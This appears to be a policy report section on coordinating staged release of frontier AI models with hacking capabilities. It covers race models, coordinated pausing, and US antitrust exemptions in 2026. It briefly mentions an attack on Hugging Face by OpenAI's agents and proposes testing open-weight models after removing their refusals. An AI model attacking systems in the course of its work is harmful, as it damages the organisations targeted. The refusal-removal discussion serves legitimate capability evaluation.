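Even if every developer wants to be careful, one mistaken release is enough for a bad result. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its release safe. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

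The curse is worst for published weights. It also depends on how closely the developers' errors are linked.

| Assumption about the five developers | Chance that at least one wrongly releases |
|---|---|
| Independent judgements, 10% error each | 41% |
| Half the time all five judge alike, otherwise independently | 25% |
| All five always judge alike | 10% |
| Shared evidence cuts each error to 3%, still independent | 14% |
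| Release only if at least three of the five judge it safe | 0.9% |

Correlated judgement reduces the curse but makes it more likely that all the companies are wrong at once. If all five rely on the same faulty test, this happens 10% of the time, compared with 1 time in 100,000 if they judge independently. Sharing evidence helps most when it also improves each judgement, for instance when one company's testers find an attack that the others had not thought of.

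A developer can allow for the curse without any agreement by treating its rivals' caution as evidence. In the earlier worked example, the chance of danger was 8%. If developers judge both safe and dangerous models correctly 90% of the time, and one judges its model safe while four others judge an equivalent model dangerous, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 98%. This figure holds only if the four have independent evidence and are holding back because of the danger. If they are short of computing power or still finishing their models, their delay is very weak evidence of danger.

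### What the race models add

The best-known model of an AI race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a single contest in which several teams compete for one prize, and a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster.

Let *s* be the leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and let Δ be its lead, measured by how much safety a follower must give up to catch up. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore accepts defeat as long as *s* is no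 more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that safe without being overtaken.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain only 20% safety. If *e* is 0.4, it can maintain 50%, and if *e* is 0.2 or less, it can be fully safe. Adding teams lowers average safety because it shortens the average lead. If capabilities are spread at random over a range of 1 and enmity is complete, average safety is 33% with two teams and 17% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so transparency can make a race more dangerous.

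Those percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and a disaster that depends only on the winner. In reality, several companies can have the same hacking capability, and any of them can release it carelessly. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which safe developers spend resources on precautions and move more slowly. The risk falls on the unsafe developer itself, which gives it more reason to be careful than a company has when outsiders suffer most of the damage.

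Two papers from autumn 2026 study the pace of development directly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed speed. In one pattern it describes, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It makes sense for the leader to pause alone because the follower's progress does not move the frontier until it draws level. But both firms may instead race, even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

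*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Fudenberg and Koh with this two-firm approach. According to its summary, firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The last finding qualifies Armstrong's result about information, because a leader can pause for a rival only if it can see how far the rival has progressed. The paper also attributes the pressure to race to discounting of the future, harm to others and the contest itself. Only the contest comes from rivals, so a company might still release too early even if all its rivals followed the same rules.

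*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the most hopeful account, in which self-interest can lead two countries to a moratorium. It sets the safety of a racing country at 0.85 and the value of winning safely at 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose the two countries are level, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, and only the winner's safety matters. Under these assumptions, a country whose rival pauses does better to pause too if *W* is below about 0.47. If its rival races, it does better to pause only if *W* is below about 0.2, which means that coming second must be nearly as good as coming first. Two companies selling similar products might see second place that way, but two governments that each fear domination would not.

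In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Those who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. The preregistered comparison between levels of risk did not show the expected effect, which makes the finding about falling behind less certain, and company boards may behave differently from participants in an experiment. Still, the finding is consistent with the models, in which the developer in second place is the most likely to abandon a staged release.

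### Should a developer relax its rules once a rival has released?

The main argument for relaxing strict rules is that a developer should count only the harm its own release adds. In the earlier worked example, releasing a model with an 8% chance of danger brought an expected harm of 80. If an equal model is already public and would cause 90% of that harm anyway, the developer's release adds only 8. Keeping strict rules would then deny its customers a useful product and prevent very little harm. It may also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

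A second, equally capable model still adds risk. If attackers have a 10% chance of getting past each company's filters in a given month, and the two chances are independent, releasing the second model raises the chance that they get past at least one company's filters from 10% to 19%. The benefit of the second release is also smaller than the developer may claim, because customers can already use the rival's model.

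It is often doubtful whether a rival's available model equals the restricted one. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports a test of simulated break-ins by the evaluation company Vals. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the model had to move from one company's network into another's. Daybreak met 27 of the 31 objectives there, and the DeepSeek model met 21. OpenAI might be tempted to lift all its restrictions because the overall scores are close, but the results from the harder scenario suggest keeping the restrictions on attacks that cross networks.

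A rival's lower prices can make one developer's staged release less effective. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in processing, compared with $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. Attackers who can do what they want with the cheaper model have little reason to open an account that OpenAI can monitor.

The greater danger is a downward spiral in which each developer compares the risk after its release with the risk just before it. Suppose five developers in turn each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by two percentage points. Each can call its own addition small, but together they add ten points. If all five had agreed beforehand to accept a total increase of at most four points, the third release would have broken the limit.

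A developer can reduce this danger by measuring added risk from a fixed starting point, such as the day before any model with the capability became public. It should relax only the restriction that the rival has made pointless. If an open-weight model finds flaws in source code as well as the restricted model does, refusing to scan a customer's own code no longer protects anyone, but refusing to write attacks that the open model cannot write still does. A rival's hosted service never justifies publishing weights, because the rival can still shut down its service but nobody can recall published weights.

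If a developer may relax a restriction because a rival has caught up, that decision needs a trigger set in advance. An outside body such as AISI could run both models on the same tests, and the developer would relax the restriction only if the rival's model matched its own on the capability in question. The testing should be done by an outside body because a company that wants to release has a reason to overrate its rivals.

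### When acting alone still helps

A staged release works best when the developer has a clear lead, because nothing a trailing rival releases can cut the hold short. But the size of the lead is hard to know. CAISI, as the US government's testing centre was then called, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That finding supports a 90-day hold against open-weight rivals, but it doesn't show how capable a closed rival's unreleased model is, and that model might come out next week.

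Staged release by a lone developer also works better when patching is quick. The 28-day process for software that updates itself fits easily into a 90-day hold. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper that compared 13 large American firms given Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain falls to about 40% when they are compared with 26 large firms from outside China. That is probably the fairer figure, because Anthropic chose large firms. The paper does not measure how many attacks were prevented, but it suggests that defenders gained something from one company acting alone.

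A developer may also set a standard that others copy. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said on 14 August that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It said it would give selected security partners access first. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected." No rule is known to have required the delay, and the White House's framework reportedly does not cover open models so far.

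*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks is too short even for the 28-day patching process, and nobody outside Z.ai knows whether it was following the American companies' example. But a developer that publishes weights did add a restricted stage, which the simple two-developer game would not predict. Z.ai could copy the idea of early access for security partners, but not a threshold for ending that stage, because Anthropic had never published one.

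## How can many developers be brought under the same release rules?

Under a shared system, every developer of an equally dangerous model would follow the same stages, tests and deadlines, so none would lose customers to a rival by waiting. The system would only have to include developers close behind the leader. A 90-day hold, for example, only has to cover those less than 90 days behind, because the others cannot release an equal model before the hold ends.

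### What a shared system needs

An agreement on release rules can only work if few developers are near the frontier, because it becomes more fragile with each one that joins. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of following a rule, the chance that all of them follow it is 73% with three developers, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI and the start-ups do not, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai also publish strong models. There are probably few enough developers for an agreement to work, but too many to rely on goodwill.

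Developers also need a common measure of capability. A partial one exists for hacking, since AISI runs the same exercises on closed and open-weight models. Those exercises become outdated within months, so some body would need the power to replace a test without renegotiating the whole agreement.

Compliance is easier to check for a release rule than for a pause in development, because anyone can see whether a company is selling a model or has published its weights. But somebody independent has to read the account records to check whether a release limited to vetted organisations has grown from 50 of them to 500 without announcement. Developers also have to lose more than they gain by breaking the rule, and no arrangement that US developers have joined so far includes a penalty.

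Finally, the same default has to apply to everyone. If one country allows release when its reviewers are late and another holds models back, developers will submit their models first to the country with the looser default. For published weights, the loosest default effectively applies worldwide, because people everywhere can download them.

### Pledges that bind only once others join

A developer that fears being the only one to wait can promise to follow a rule once enough rivals have made the same promise. Anthropic has a looser version of this, in which it aims to follow stricter recommendations when it is confident that other developers do so, without stating how many.

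The choice of number matters. In a five-developer version of the earlier two-developer game, each developer gets 4 if everybody rushes, loses 2 by staging its own release, and gains 1.5 for every rival that stages.

| The pledge takes effect when | Each signatory gets | Each developer outside gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five sign | 5 | 8.5 |
| Four of the five sign | 6.5 | 10 |
| All five sign | 8 | Nobody is outside |

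In every row, signatories do better than the 4 they would get without a pledge, but developers outside do better still. With a threshold of three, a fourth developer that joins gets 6.5 instead of 8.5, so it has a reason to stay out. A threshold of five removes that incentive because the pledge collapses if anyone refuses, but it also gives every developer a veto. A similar requirement has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, from taking effect until all 44 named countries ratify it.

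The table also overstates the value of partial pledges. One careless release of a dangerous hacking capability can cancel the benefit of every other developer holding it back, so a pledge signed by three of five developers might achieve almost nothing. It would be better to define the threshold by capability, so that the pledge takes effect once every developer within 90 days of the frontier has signed.

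### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a scheme that starts from a failed test. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers are told and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
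5. Developers resume work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause. They could also hire a single auditor to test all their models, and pause if any model failed. In the last version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

A narrower version of the scheme could work for staged release. If one model failed a test, no equally capable model could advance to its next release stage, but research would continue. This would be less burdensome and easier to check, but it would not address accidents during training.

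Shared pauses also spread false alarms from one developer to the rest. If five developers each run four tests a year, and every test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 64%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the first would reduce that chance to about 5%. But if each test catches 70% of dangerous models, only 49% of those models would fail both. A sensible compromise is to pause for a few days after the first failure and for longer only if the second test confirms it.

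A developer in second place might welcome a pause that stops the leader, and might report a questionable test failure to trigger one. An outside body should therefore control the tests that can pause all developers. That body could also tell the other companies what capability to look for without revealing how the first company produced it.

### Auditors, suppliers and buyers

Licensed auditors could apply one standard to many companies. The Frontier Act would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that did not comply. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced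 in US House with narrowed preemption*, says this power includes emergency orders to suspend deployment. The auditors would still have to use the same triggers to synchronise releases.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary route. The government would authorise several private certifiers, and a developer that met a certifier's standard would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection gives companies a reason to join without being ordered to. Competition between certifiers could improve the tests, but it could also draw developers to the most lenient certifier, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. If a certifier makes a mistake, victims may be unable to recover their losses from the protected developer.

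Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to a developer that skips a release stage. In principle, they have a lot of leverage. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that, over eleven months, Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion. But a supplier with that much revenue at stake has little reason to slow its customer down. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so a refusal could look like an attack on a competitor. And no cloud company can stop people from running downloaded weights on their own machines.

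An insurer has a better motive because it pays if things go wrong, but it has few past losses to base its prices on. A developer can also go without insurance unless a law or a large customer requires it. Government buyers could act soonest by writing the release stages into their contracts, but this would bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

### Why agreeing to delay can be illegal

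The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without weighing their benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. Two companies that agree to keep a product off the market for 90 days are limiting output, which Just Security describes as potentially illegal *per se*.

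Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so an administration that supports an agreement between developers cannot remove all the legal risk.

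In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. The members were already sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026).

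Antitrust officials are less worried. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

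The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to concern cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Sharing details of an attack is probably lawful already, and the government said as much about cybersecurity in 2014. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about release timing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

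Companies can reduce the antitrust risk without an exemption. Each may independently copy a rival's published rule, because the Sherman Act punishes agreements, not similar conduct. A company that waits because a statute requires it to has not conspired with anyone either. Conditional pledges are riskier, since a court could read "we will wait if you will" as an offer that the rival accepted.

### The Latta amendment

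Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June and intended for the annual defence bill. The exemption would cover sharing information about serious AI risks and coordinating strategies to reduce them by delaying or limiting a model's release, use or development.

The listed risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. Theft of a model by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran can also qualify. Before a coordinated delay, the companies must give the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The companies do not need approval, and the notice stays secret.

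If somebody sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. They also need internal controls on how they use what they learn from each other.

On 23 July, Latta and eight colleagues introduced a separate bill in the U.S. House, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a U.S. Senate bill of the same name (2026), which differs from the June amendment in several ways.

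| | Latta amendment, June | Senate bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Exchanging information or help to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on a delay |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| How companies lose protection | They fail to prove their case, or either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive conduct | They fail to prove their case; a court can also stop a delay that would probably raise overall risk |
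| Time limit on the delay | None | None |

The Senate text is clearer for companies because it expressly covers the agreement. Latta's amendment would let an agency remove the protection through its own finding, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against joining. Neither text requires anyone to delay a model or penalizes a company for leaving an agreement.

The House probably left the amendment out of its defence bill, which passed on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not list it among the bill's technology provisions, and Latta introduced the separate bill the next day. Senators, however, had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Asianet Newsable relays a similar Bloomberg report based on one unnamed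 person.

The defence bill was not yet final at the start of December. Senator Tim Kaine expected the two chambers to settle it at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still trying to attach chip export controls to it. If the final text omits the exemption, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

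### Would an exemption protect the largest companies?

By October, companies had gone beyond asking for information-sharing and had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have similar doubts.

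A joint delay hurts a newcomer more than an established company. Suppose a large developer earns $8 million a day from its old model and would earn $10 million from the new one. While it waits, it loses a fifth of its possible income. A start-up that has to delay its first model loses all of its possible income. Large companies could therefore prefer long delays for reasons that have little to do with safety.

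The drafting adds to this concern. Both texts state that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but neither repeats that limit for coordinated delays. Because the notice is secret, a start-up might not know that its larger rivals had agreed on a restriction. Neither text gives smaller developers a right to join the discussion.

The Just Security article replies that the burden of proof, the narrow purpose and the government's power to seek a court order make abuse highly unlikely. It adds that the exemption would protect smaller developers, who currently have fewer ways to cooperate. Its writers have an interest in the bill because they developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Their argument is strong against open price-fixing but weaker against a good-faith hold that lasts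 too long.

A safer exemption would expire after 90 days unless the companies renewed it with new evidence. Any developer with an equally capable model could join on the same terms. The existence and length of each delay would be public, but the technical risk would stay secret. The antitrust agencies could help sooner by issuing new guidance, which Lawfare also recommends, though guidance would not stop private lawsuits. Both guidance and an exemption were needed for cybersecurity, where the agencies issued their statement in April 2014 and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

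### What companies and governments have agreed

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Notebookcheck lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and says both companies then endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that the industry may have to pace development so that society can prepare.

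Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three escalating steps, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The first is independent evaluators with employee-like access to a company's systems, followed by coordination between companies and then between countries. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he also asked for a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on pace. Altman matched the commitment on evaluators, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

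On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House accord with six companies followed four days later.

| Arrangement | Actual commitment | Shared release rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None; a request to the government | No |
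| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Anthropic and OpenAI will admit outside evaluators | No |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for incidents | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |

The commitment on evaluators is the most useful of these, because evaluators could check compliance with a shared rule if one existed. OpenAI's November proposal for common safeguard requirements came closest to such a rule.

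A federal law is now somewhat more likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised Frontier Act would override only weaker state laws and add audit rules for AI that helps build new AI. But President Trump could veto a bill, and he has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

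### Developers abroad and excluded defenders

A US law can apply to a foreign company that sells a hosted model to Americans, but it cannot easily stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights in China. Amodei thinks that the need to keep a lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

Rivals have accepted checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. A ban on possessing dangerous models would be much harder to verify than a missile agreement, because a copy of a model fits on a few disks. An agreement on when to publish such models would not need that kind of inspection.

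American developers could also lengthen their lead by acting together. Just Security explains that a Chinese company may need access to only one of several comparable models to distil their capabilities, so one American company's restricted stage achieves little if another opens its model to everyone. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used by Chinese laboratories to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. These figures come from people who want the exemption, and they don't show how much a 90-day restriction would add to the lead.

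A country has little reason to enforce the delay before general release if its own hospitals and power companies cannot use the restricted model. In return for its cooperation, some of its cyber defenders should get early access. Governments that do not trust each other enough for that, such as those of the United States and China, could still exchange reports of flaws and finished patches, since each country benefits when the other secures software that both use.

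### Open weights and small developers

Developers could share a deadline, counted from the day the first of them opens a vetted stage for a new capability. If that happens on 1 January and the hold lasts 90 days, a company that finishes an equally capable hosted model on 15 February would wait 45 days, until 1 April, and one that finishes in June would not wait at all. Late entrants would therefore wait less than the leader, which partly answers the objection that the rule favours incumbents.

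Models with published weights need a stricter rule. The tester should first remove the model's refusals, as a user could, and then measure what it can do. If the modified model is no more dangerous than one already available for download, the developer could publish at once. Otherwise it should wait for an explicit decision. In 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but he expected that this could change. Claude Mythos Preview appeared a year later, so a capability test is safer than a permanent exemption for open models.

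Small companies need protection from paperwork more than from testing, because running AISI's simulated attacks costs much less than paying for lawyers, customer vetting and daily log reviews. A revenue threshold, such as the $500 million in the Great American AI Act draft, spares start-ups this expense, but it also exempts a small company that publishes a very dangerous model.

The rules could use a company's revenue to determine whether it must write frameworks and hire auditors, and a model's measured capability to determine whether its release must wait. A fixed capability threshold would cover more small companies each year as the technology spreads, a problem Ball raises about rules based on models. Measuring each new model against what the public can already use would avoid this problem.

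### Are shared stages unworkable?

A sceptic could accept all these mechanisms and still expect them to fail. The developer most likely to refuse the rules is one just behind the leader, and it may be in another country and may publish its model weights. Congress took 20 months to follow guidance on sharing cyber-threat information with a law, and that was a much simpler subject. At the pace AISI estimated in February, AI hacking capability could increase more than tenfold in that time. By the time many governments agreed on a test, models would have advanced beyond it. Careful companies would then lose customers to companies that didn't follow the outdated rule.

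A partial answer is to start with a narrower agreement. It could cover one capability, a 90-day hold and only the few developers close enough to having that capability to break the hold. It could also end the hold for everyone as soon as an equally capable model is freely available, so members would wait only while waiting helps. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they studied began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest, much as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing its weights.

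That reply works for hacking, where a few months are enough to patch a good deal of software, but not for biological weapons. A hold there would have to last for years and bind developers who are years behind the leader, including companies that do not exist yet. None of the pledges, exemptions or accords of 2026 is close to achieving this, and an agreement that could would probably need governments to control who can train such models.
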